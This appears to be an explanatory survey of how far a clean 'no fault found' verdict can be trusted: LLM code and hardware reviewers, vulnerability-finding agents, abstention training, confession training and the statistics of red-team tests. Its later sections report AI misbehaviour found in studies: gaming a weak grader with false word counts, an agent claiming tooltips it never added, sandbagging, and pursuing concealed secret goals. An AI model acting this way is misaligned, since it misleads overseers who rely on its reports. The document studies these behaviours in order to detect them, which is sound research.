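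| Models and labels | Bare verdict | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, released labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Newer models, released labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Newer models, labels corrected after a search for counterexamples | 3.7 | 5.9 |

With the corrected labels, the newer models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain and fix. The longer prompt still raises the false rejection rate, but that rate is now low. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement over the original study comes from better models, because the settings and system prompts also changed.

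The labels were wrong partly because of a programming mistake. In the released version of MBPP, one of the three benchmarks, each test file defined a function containing three checks but never called it. The verification step therefore passed every program that loaded, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones failed. Those 533 entries contained only 91 different correct programs, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times.

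Stronger tests removed some but not all of the defective programs. Farrag then searched for inputs that made the remaining "correct" programs fail, concentrating on the 135 that at least one model had rejected under the longer prompt. Of these, 77 were defective, 23 had no defect that the search could find, and most of the rest had ambiguous requirements. The search also found two defective programs outside this group, for a total of 79.

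One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, a program labelled "correct" returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The label was a false report that the program had no defect, based on a few tests that had found none. The models' rejections of programs labelled "correct" had been counted as errors, but they helped to expose the false label. The last large group of defective programs to be discovered contained 39 programs, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of them.

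These programs also show that approvals are less reliable than the 0.8% suggests. The benchmark's makers and the stronger tests had missed the defects in all 79. Under the longer prompt, the six models gave about 474 verdicts on these programs, and Farrag's counts imply that about 285 were rejections, so roughly 40% were approvals. The approval rate for such defects may be higher still, since the search concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected. But 29 of the 79 fail only at numeric limits, such as integers too large for the language to store, which some reviewers would reasonably ignore.

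### How the share of faulty code changes a rejection

As with the monitor's alarms in the first section, a larger share of rejections is mistaken when defects are rare. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-rejection rate $f$, the share of rejections that concern correct code is

$$\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f + br}.$$

With the explain-and-fix prompt and the corrected labels, if 10 of 100 submitted programs were defective, the models would reject 5.3 correct programs and 9.9 defective ones, so 34.7% of rejections would be mistaken. If 30 were defective, they would reject 4.1 correct programs and 29.8 defective ones, and 12.1% of rejections would be mistaken. If only one were defective, about 85% of rejections would be mistaken.

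Approvals are more reliable. When 10% of programs are defective, a false-acceptance rate of 0.8% means that fewer than one in every 1,000 approved programs is defective. If all the defects were as hard to see as those in the 79 mislabelled programs, about 4.5% of approved programs would be defective.

Explanations and fixes give a developer something to check. When the models rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. When they rejected a program that Farrag still considered correct, 28.9% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run, so a developer who applied them without testing could introduce a bug into correct code.

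Letting a reviewer run code did not solve the problem. A coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct. Some of these may have been defective, because this comparison used the labels from before the search for counterexamples. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix, so it never checked whether the fault it had reported was real.

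### Hardware code

Hardware engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, where correctness also depends on timing and the number of bits in each signal. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers on 114 pairs of correct and buggy Verilog modules, showing them one module at a time. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. The table shows five of the reviewers, and its last column shows how an approval changes the odds of a bug.

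| Reviewer | Buggy modules caught | Correct modules rejected | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.45 |

An approval from GPT-4.1 is worth about as much as one from Claude Haiku 5.5, although GPT-4.1 rejects most correct modules. For its users the trouble is that they seldom get an approval and can't trust a rejection. Only Llama's approvals are weak. (Gemini's zero rests on 114 buggy modules, so its true miss rate could be around 3%.)

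Catching a bug doesn't always mean understanding it. Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

Mahmud also found that a simple change, asking for the reason before the verdict, reduced false rejection. In the standard format, the verdict came first, and Gemma 4 once answered "correct" and then explained why the module was buggy. The new order raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step did not help when the verdict still came first, but both changes together raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%.

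This may explain part of Jin and Chen's result, because in their longer prompts they also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not correct the verdict. It can't account for the whole result, because false rejection also rose for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Farrag's study, where the model ran at a high effort setting and presumably reasoned before it answered.

The hardware results also suggest that testing with artificial bugs makes approvals look safer than they are. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in only 9 of 504, probably because a changed operator stands out, whereas a real bug sits in code that its author meant to look right.

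### Whole projects

In the tests so far, the reviewer saw everything it needed on one page. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents by having them search whole repositories for 265 known security faults. It then ran the agents on 24 current projects, or large parts of them, to see how many of their warnings were false.

| Agent | Known faults found, C/C++ | Known faults found, Java | False warnings, C/C++ | False warnings, Java |
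|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 63.9% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 81.8% |

The last two columns give the share of warnings that were false, not the share of sound code that the agents flagged, so they can't go into the odds formula. Codex's low figures rest on only 44 warnings. Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, including its own. People checked 621 of these labels across all the tools in the study and agreed with 94% of them, but if Codex made the same error in detecting a defect and in labelling the warning, its share of false warnings would still look too low.

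Both agents missed about 40% of the known C/C++ faults, so a report from them of no faults in a project is much weaker evidence than the approval of a short program. In 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45, the search was incomplete because the agent had not recognised a relevant function or had not examined the places that used it.

Models can struggle to rule out a defect even when they are asked about one specific warning. At the Chinese company Tencent, a static analyser (a program that looks for faults without running the code) raises many alarms, and developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, asked models to judge 433 alarms, of which 105 were real. With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 confirmed 83% of the real faults but dismissed only 26% of the false alarms. Of the alarms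 it dismissed, 17% were real, not much below the 24% among all alarms.

Each alarm named a specific fault and its location, so the model didn't have to work out what to look for. But to clear an alarm, it had to show that no run of the program could trigger the fault. A tool called LLM4PFA helped by working out the conditions for reaching the fault and having the model judge whether they could all be true at once. With the tool, the same model confirmed 88% of the real faults and cleared 94% of the false alarms, and only 4% of the alarms it cleared were real. These models are old, but the improvement came from the method, since the model stayed the same.

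### Code that nobody wrote

Some defects are missing code, such as a permission check, the handling of a particular case or the release of memory. Developers usually review a change as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A check that nobody wrote doesn't appear in the diff, although a deleted one would appear as a removed line.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give the example of a web application that returns an invoice when a logged-in user requests it by number. Nothing checks that the invoice belongs to that user, so anyone with an account can read everyone's invoices. The same lines would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents, and safe if another part of the program already limited users to their own invoices. A reviewer therefore has to know what the application is meant to allow and look well beyond those lines.

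This turns around the usual asymmetry between finding a bug and ruling one out. For any one access to data, a reviewer can point at a check that exists but has to search all the relevant code to show that there is none. With $G(c,a)$ for "check $c$ protects access $a$", a sound and a flawed application satisfy

$$\forall a\, \exists c : G(c,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists a\, \forall c : \neg G(c,a).$$

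The clean report still has to cover every access, but for each access it can cite a line of code as evidence.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLINT, a tool built on this principle. A language model lists each access to stored data and the checks that are supposed to protect it. FLINT accepts the model's list of accesses, but a separate program must verify every check in the code before FLINT counts the access as safe. The researchers gave FLINT 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, and none made it count an access known to be unprotected as safe.

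This strictness means FLINT can clear much less code. On five complete applications, it cleared 43% of the functions that answer requests, and 49% still had a definite finding.

Verification matters because a check can look right without protecting anything. In one business-intelligence platform, a function checks whether the user may delete an access token before deleting it. But it builds the token's description from the user's own identity, so the check always passes, and any user who knows another user's token number can delete that token. When the researchers asked the model for flaws in this code, it reported none. FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack. In 40 of them the check was missing, and in 41 the code checked the wrong object.

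### Working out which check is missing

One way to infer a missing check is to look at similar code. If a program tests in one place whether a pointer is empty and uses the same pointer elsewhere without the test, one of the two places is probably wrong. FLINT applies this idea to functions that handle the same type of object. In a plugin for the chat software Mattermost, the functions for deleting and editing a comment check whether the user wrote it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment does not. Of the 112 vulnerabilities, this was the only one that FLINT found by comparing similar functions. The method can't find a missing check when every similar function lacks it.

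Another way is to ask what the developer must have assumed. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a function that cancels a payment after checking only that the payment belongs to the right website and is still pending. The developer apparently assumed that anyone on the same site may cancel it. The paper's tool, CREED, uses a model to list such assumptions, judge whether they are reasonable and work out when they would fail.

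CREED explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, compared with 34 when the same model reasoned without this method. It produced 7.9 findings for each known vulnerability it explained, though many of the other findings were also real. The researchers read the first finding for each function, and 37 of 50 described a real fault. In 33 of the 50 cases, CREED reported the known fault in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. It examines one function at a time, and most of the false findings the researchers read were about risks that other code already handled.

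Telling an agent where to look may matter even more. Yang, Kang and colleagues asked reviewers about particular functions from 69 published vulnerabilities, before and after the vulnerabilities were repaired. All the reviewers in this table used the same language model.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, free to search the repository | 91.9% | 12.3% |
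| Codex, free to search the repository | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| The model alone, with selected code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |

The coding agents did better than FLINT here, mainly because FLINT kept flagging repairs it could not verify. But the agents knew which function to examine. When Duarte and colleagues asked a plain agent to audit whole applications, it found only 3 of 30 known access faults. It could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped by declaring itself finished.

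ABSENTIA used the same model as this agent and found 19 of the 30 faults. It maps every route, meaning every kind of request the application accepts, and gives each route to an agent. That agent lists what the route should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break each guarantee. ABSENTIA stopped reporting 17 of the 19 faults once developers had repaired them. Another model confirmed 51% of all ABSENTIA's findings. Two conventional analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 faults.

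### Whether absence is the harder side

In short programs and hardware modules, most models find it harder to recognize correct code than to catch buggy code. They usually err by reporting defects that don't exist, so their approval is useful evidence that the code has no bugs, at least none as visible as those in the tests. In whole projects, agents more often miss real faults because they never examine the relevant code, so a clean report is much weaker evidence.

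The evidence doesn't show that missing code is generally harder to notice than wrong code. In Li and colleagues' C/C++ projects, Codex found 68% of the cases in which a program never releases memory, and Claude Code found 80%. They found only 40% and 36% of the cases in which a program uses memory it has already released, where the faulty code is present for a reviewer to see. A missing release may be easier to find because every line that reserves memory needs a matching release, so a reviewer can check those lines one by one. When the researchers also gave the agents the names of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, the agents found 90% and 96% of the missing releases. But the two kinds of fault came from different files, and some of those files may have been easier to review.

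Yang, Kang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they altered 31 repaired functions so that the check remained but no longer worked. Claude Code flagged 27 of these and Codex flagged 30, about the same rates as for the original vulnerabilities. But some of the originals also had a faulty check rather than none, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

A decisive test would start with sound functions from real projects and make two faulty copies of each. One copy would lack a necessary piece of code, such as a permission check, and the other would contain a broken version of it. The same attack or input would expose both faults. Reviewers would see one copy at a time, sometimes with the function named and sometimes with only the repository, and the researchers would compare recall at equal false-rejection rates. The researchers would also have to search every original for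 hidden defects, whether or not a model had rejected it. If reviewers missed more of the absent pieces even when they knew which function to examine, absent code would itself be harder to detect than broken code. If they did so only when they had to search the repository, the difficulty would be knowing where the code belongs.

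## Whether training gives models the ability or moves the threshold

Training can easily make a model say "nothing found" more often. That is an improvement only if the model still catches as many real faults while raising fewer false alarms. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 items, 100 of which contain a fault. The table shows the judge's results before training and after two kinds of training.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Clean reports | Faulty items among them |
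|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 660 | 30 (4.5%) |
| After a real gain | 70% | 10% | 840 | 30 (3.6%) |
| After a shift of threshold | 41% | 10% | 869 | 59 (6.8%) |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 88% with the real gain and to 85% with the shift. Sensitivity (the d′ of signal detection theory) rises from 1.05 to 1.81 with the real gain but stays at 1.05 with the shift. The shift also makes a clean report less reliable than before. The operator could have produced the same shift without training, by requiring more evidence before the original judge raised a flag. Rewording the prompts of clinical judges also mostly shifted the threshold.

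### Training on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to fix CLIP's trouble with negation by supplying the captions its training data lacked. They started with about 10 million captioned images from the web. For each image, a language model listed the objects in the caption and proposed others that would suit the scene but were absent. An object detector checked both lists against the image. The language model then worked the absent objects into three new captions per image, about 30 million in all. A second set of about 40 million captions gave each image one correct description and three wrong ones.

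CLIP trained on the first set with its usual matching task. In some runs it also had to pick the correct description from the four in the second set. The table shows percentage scores on photos.

| Model and extra training | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP, original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
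| CLIP, negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP, negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP, none | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP, original captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| NegCLIP, negated captions | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP, negated captions and multiple choice | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Training CLIP on negated captions raised its score on negated retrieval by 9.8 points, but training it on the original captions, which had no added negation, raised the score by 6.5. Retrieval is also weak evidence that a model understands negation, because the rest of a caption is often enough to find the right picture. The gains in multiple choice are more convincing, because ignoring "not" leads to wrong answers there, and training on the original captions didn't produce them.

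The multiple-choice training made up only 1% of the weight in CLIP's combined training objective, yet it lowered ordinary retrieval by 4.3 points compared with training on negated captions alone. On video, CLIP ended up worse than before any extra training, falling from 50.6% to 46.9% on ordinary queries and from 45.8% to 43.9% on negated ones. NegCLIP kept its ordinary scores on both photos and video.

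The same language model helped write the training captions and the test questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that model's style. Fine-tuning may also partly bring out something CLIP had already learned, since a later method got CLIP to respond to "no" just by shifting its internal state.

### Learning to stop after an impossible step

Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, taught small transformers to recognise that a connection doesn't exist. The models had to find routes through a network of points, some joined by one-way links. They had to learn the links from example routes, without ever seeing a map.

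The researchers added examples that began correctly, took one step along a link that doesn't exist, and ended with an abort token. The model received feedback only on the abort token, so it learned to recognise the bad step without learning to make it.

To do this, the model has to evaluate both ends of a step together. Suppose the links A→C and B→D exist but A→D and B→C don't. If the model scored each end separately and added the two scores, the combined score of the two real links would equal that of the two missing links, so no threshold could separate the real links from the missing ones.

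Feng and colleagues worked out a one-layer transformer that solves the problem. One attention head looks up which links leave the previous point $p$. The next part of the network has a unit for every point $v$, which computes

$$\max(0,\; \mathbf{1}[i=v] + A_{pv} - 1),$$

where $i$ is the current point and $A_{pv}$ is 1 if the link from $p$ to $v$ exists and 0 otherwise. The unit becomes active only if the model has just moved to $v$ along a real link. The abort signal is on by default and an active unit switches it off, much as "twitter" switches off the web-address feature in GPT-2. The trained models perform the same check the other way round, with units that write a strong abort signal after a bad step.

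On held-out routes, the larger models gave the abort token an average probability of 99.7% after a planted bad step and less than 0.1% after a valid one. This is a real ability, since a shift of threshold alone could not produce such high recall with so few false alarms. Blocking attention to the previous point cut the abort probability from 98.7% to 0.8% when the destination was still reachable. When the models planned their own routes, 94% to 99% of their aborts were justified, meaning that no valid route could have continued from there.

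That last figure is precision, which doesn't measure how many errors a model misses. In a maze task, Feng and colleagues had the model start again whenever it aborted. This reduced the share of final routes that went through a wall from 22.5% to 13.7%, so the model still missed many of these errors. Another 20% to 23% of routes ended in the wrong place, an error that the abort examples did not include. In an arithmetic puzzle, where the only errors in the abort examples were wrong results, 24% of the final answers used a number that wasn't available.

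The models learned something about dead ends, though no label marked them. When a valid step led to a point from which the destination was unreachable, they gave the abort token an average probability of 72%. But 37% of the planted bad steps also led to dead ends, and correct routes never did, so the models could have learned this from the examples.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

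When a model gives an ordinary answer, it implicitly reports that no information needed for the answer is missing. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight, a model that names a dose has overlooked the missing weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer or answer only with caveats. On these questions, two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

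To find out which kind of training was responsible, the researchers tested Tülu 3, whose developers published the model at each stage. Learning from example answers and from preferences between answers mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

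Some evidence suggests that the models still noticed the problem but had become more willing to answer. Their reasoning often expressed doubts that were absent from the final answer, and a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to say so. But doubts in the reasoning are an unreliable sign of detection, because the models also voiced them about answerable questions. As a result, precision fell when Kirichenko and colleagues counted these doubts as abstention.

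### Noticing that information is missing and answering anyway

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used questions with missing information and measured separately how often a model's reasoning noted the gap and how often its final answer abstained. The original models noted the gap in about half the cases but abstained in only about a fifth.

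Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model judges that information is missing, it must stop and report this. Training starts with 1,091 examples of this format, followed by reinforcement learning. The table compares the method with plain reinforcement learning and with a prompt that tells the model to check for missing information. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and d′ is calculated from the two abstention rates.

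| Model and method | Reasoning notes the gap | Abstains when information is missing | Abstains when nothing is missing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | above 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, plain training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
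| Qwen3-Thinking, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | above 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, plain training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminates the cases in which a model notes the gap and answers anyway. But d′ gives no sign that the models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Most of the change looks like a shift of threshold, and a prompt alone achieved about the same sensitivity. (This is a rough calculation, because d′ assumes normal distributions and is very sensitive to small errors when false alarms are this rare.)

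The shift is still useful, because the original models answered far too often. By the odds formula in the first section, an answer from the original DeepSeek model multiplies the odds that information is missing by 0.81. After Judge-Then-Solve, it multiplies them by 0.12. For Qwen, the factor falls from 0.79 to 0.29. However, DeepSeek's share of correct answers to answerable questions also fell, from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

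The reward largely determines where the threshold ends up. Gu and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for a needless abstention. Let $q$ be the chance that information is missing and $a$ the chance of a correct answer if it isn't. Abstaining then earns $q-(1-q)$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)a$, so abstaining pays when

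$$q > \frac{1+a}{2+a}.$$

For a model that solves 90% of answerable questions, the threshold is 66%. Without the penalty for needless abstention, it would be 47%. (The reward also has terms for format, consistency and length, but these barely affect the choice.)

### Confessions

Agents that overclaim often already have the facts, so developers might only need to make them report those facts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

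Training rewards the answer for correctness, style and safety, as usual. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore report the cheating without losing any reward it gained that way.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of the failures went unconfessed. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

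*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. A lie in the confession may also have a 50% chance of succeeding, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by showing how. Honesty earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time.

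In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader that couldn't count words reliably. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same grader scored the confessions, yet the model became more honest in them and eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

The argument is much weaker for clean confessions. To check "I followed every instruction", the grader has to review the whole answer again and may miss the same fault again. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed failures occurred because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. Training in honesty can't make a model report a fault it hasn't noticed.

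Barak and colleagues compared a model before and after training and found that training made it more likely to admit bad behaviour and had little effect when there was none to admit. This fits a real gain, though in candour rather than in noticing faults. In many of the improved cases, the model had mentioned the behaviour before training but said it was unsure whether it had occurred. On a test of sandbagging, the model seemed to get worse, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly about everything it is asked and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

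A confession helps only someone who reads it. The main answer can still overclaim, because the honesty reward doesn't apply to it.

### From factual errors to hidden goals

Training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit another. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model had to reply honestly.

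The researchers next gave the model tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When they asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without a secret goal. Training on small factual errors therefore transferred to a very different kind of admission.

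But the secret goal was in the model's instructions, so the model didn't have to discover anything. It confessed to the goal whether or not it had carried it out, so the result is weak evidence of whether it reported its actions accurately. It also pursued the secret goals as successfully as before.

False confessions can also be a problem. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had no implanted misbehaviour but still produced a specific, alarming confession, with details that depended largely on the question. Honesty training could also make the model worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the main model works.

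### Designing the training data

Suppose that 90% of training items contain a fault and each correct verdict earns one point. A model that always flags earns 90% of the points. A useful judge with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% earns only

$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 81.5\%.$$

Training would therefore favour the useless model. Using a realistic base rate doesn't solve this, because a model that never flags anything would then earn nearly all the points.

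Matched pairs remove both shortcuts. Each faulty item is paired with a clean version, and the model gets a point only if it judges both correctly, so always giving the same answer scores zero. The two versions should differ only in the fault, or the model may learn to detect traces of the editing. The developer then has to set the threshold on separate data with a realistic base rate of faults, because a threshold learned from balanced pairs may cause too many false alarms when faults are rare.

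When a log is incomplete, a model should be able to answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". Suppose a log records only half of an agent's actions. If unsafe actions are rare, "no unsafe action occurred" will usually be true, and a grader that checks only whether it was true will reward a report that the log doesn't justify. The grader should instead give credit for "unknown" when the log is incomplete and penalise it when the log is enough to answer the question. Training data could include each case twice, once with an incomplete log and once with a log that is enough to answer the question.

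Reports of an agent's own work need a similar balance. Yang and colleagues warn that if training rewards only the absence of false claims, the agent can do well by leaving things out. They propose comparing overstated, faithful and over-cautious reports of the same work, which should all get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had none. A faithful correction would keep the claim about the other six and flag the button, while an over-cautious one would withdraw the whole claim. Yang and colleagues haven't tested this scheme, and caution that training against an imperfect detector of false claims might teach agents to evade it.

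Developers must also decide whether the model should practise making mistakes. Feng and colleagues avoided such practice by giving no feedback on the bad step. Li and colleagues deliberately trained their model to give wrong answers so that it would have its own mistakes to admit. Answer keys also need care, because a correct answer earns no reward if a model-written key omits it.

### Transfer to new kinds of absence

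The best evidence that training transfers comes from tests on new subjects and new kinds of admission. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and also tested on history, science and medicine. Li and colleagues trained a model to admit factual errors, and it then also admitted secret goals. In both cases, the model's difficulty before training was often in acting on something it had already noticed or been told.

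The evidence that training improves a model's ability to notice what is missing is much narrower. Feng and colleagues' models became very good at detecting missing links, but in mazes they overlooked routes that ended in the wrong place. None of these experiments trained a model on one kind of omission and then tested whether it found another, such as a fact left out of a clinical note.

Researchers could test this with three versions of the same model. One would train on pairs of questions with and without a missing premise, another would train on the same questions with a false statement in place of the gap, and the third would get no extra training. All three would score clinical notes and agent logs, some of which lacked a fact or a required step. If training on missing premises gave the highest paired discrimination on the notes and logs, it would have taught a general ability to notice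 absence. If it changed only how often the model reported that something was missing, it would have moved the threshold. If the improvement was limited to missing premises, developers would need separate training data for each kind of omission.

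## How much a clean result can prove

After training a fault out of a model, developers usually test the model again. If the fault doesn't reappear, the clean test becomes part of their case for releasing the model. Readers take "we tested for this and found nothing" to describe how the model will behave in use, including in situations nobody tested. How much evidence of safety a clean test provides depends on how likely the test was to find the fault if it was still there.

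The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned in 1995 that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. They had in mind readers who take a small medical trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments as proof that there is none, when such a trial could easily miss a real difference. But the warning doesn't apply to a search that would almost certainly have found the thing if it were present. Someone who opens a cupboard in good light and sees no vacuum cleaner has excellent evidence that it isn't there.

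### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in an unknown share $p$ of cases, and $n$ independent trials produce no failure. The probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

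This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and for that many trials the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58% (the exact formula gives 0.57%). The true rate may well be zero, but the clean test doesn't rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would mean 5,700 failures if the model handled a million similar requests.

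Small tests rule out very little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false signals in 20 components where there was nothing to find, and gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-signal rate. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The upper limit for the share of papers citing such a check was 27.8%, calculated with a slightly different formula. Navaie concludes that these checks can't be common, but the data would also fit a practice found in a quarter of all papers.

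### What a clean result does to the odds

The rule of three gives a limit but doesn't say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial produces harmful output if the model is unacceptably risky, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. A clean result in $n$ independent trials multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptably risky by

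$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $n = 1$, this is the odds formula from the first section, where $q_1$ is recall and $q_0$ is the false-alarm rate. Even an acceptable model may occasionally produce something harmful, so $q_0$ needn't be zero. In most of the examples, Kaur assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a risky one, and the table uses that assumption.

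| Failure rate of the risky model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Passing multiplies the odds of risk by | Prompts needed to cut its chance of passing below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 299,572 |

Testing 299 prompts without a failure is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. But passing 520 prompts is almost no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because a model that fails that rarely would nearly always pass them all. These rare failures matter most when a single one could be catastrophic.

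The third column also depends on what counts as acceptable. If acceptable meant never failing, a clean result at the 1% rate would multiply the odds by 0.005 instead of 0.07.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result would have to cut those odds to one hundredth. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time.

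Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a 1% failure rate with 520 prompts. But a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single one also suggests a safer model, as Kaur acknowledges. The clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

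### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

Like a monitor's clean report, a clean test is informative only if the two rates in the formula differ. Kaur gives the example of skilled testers whose campaign would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1%.

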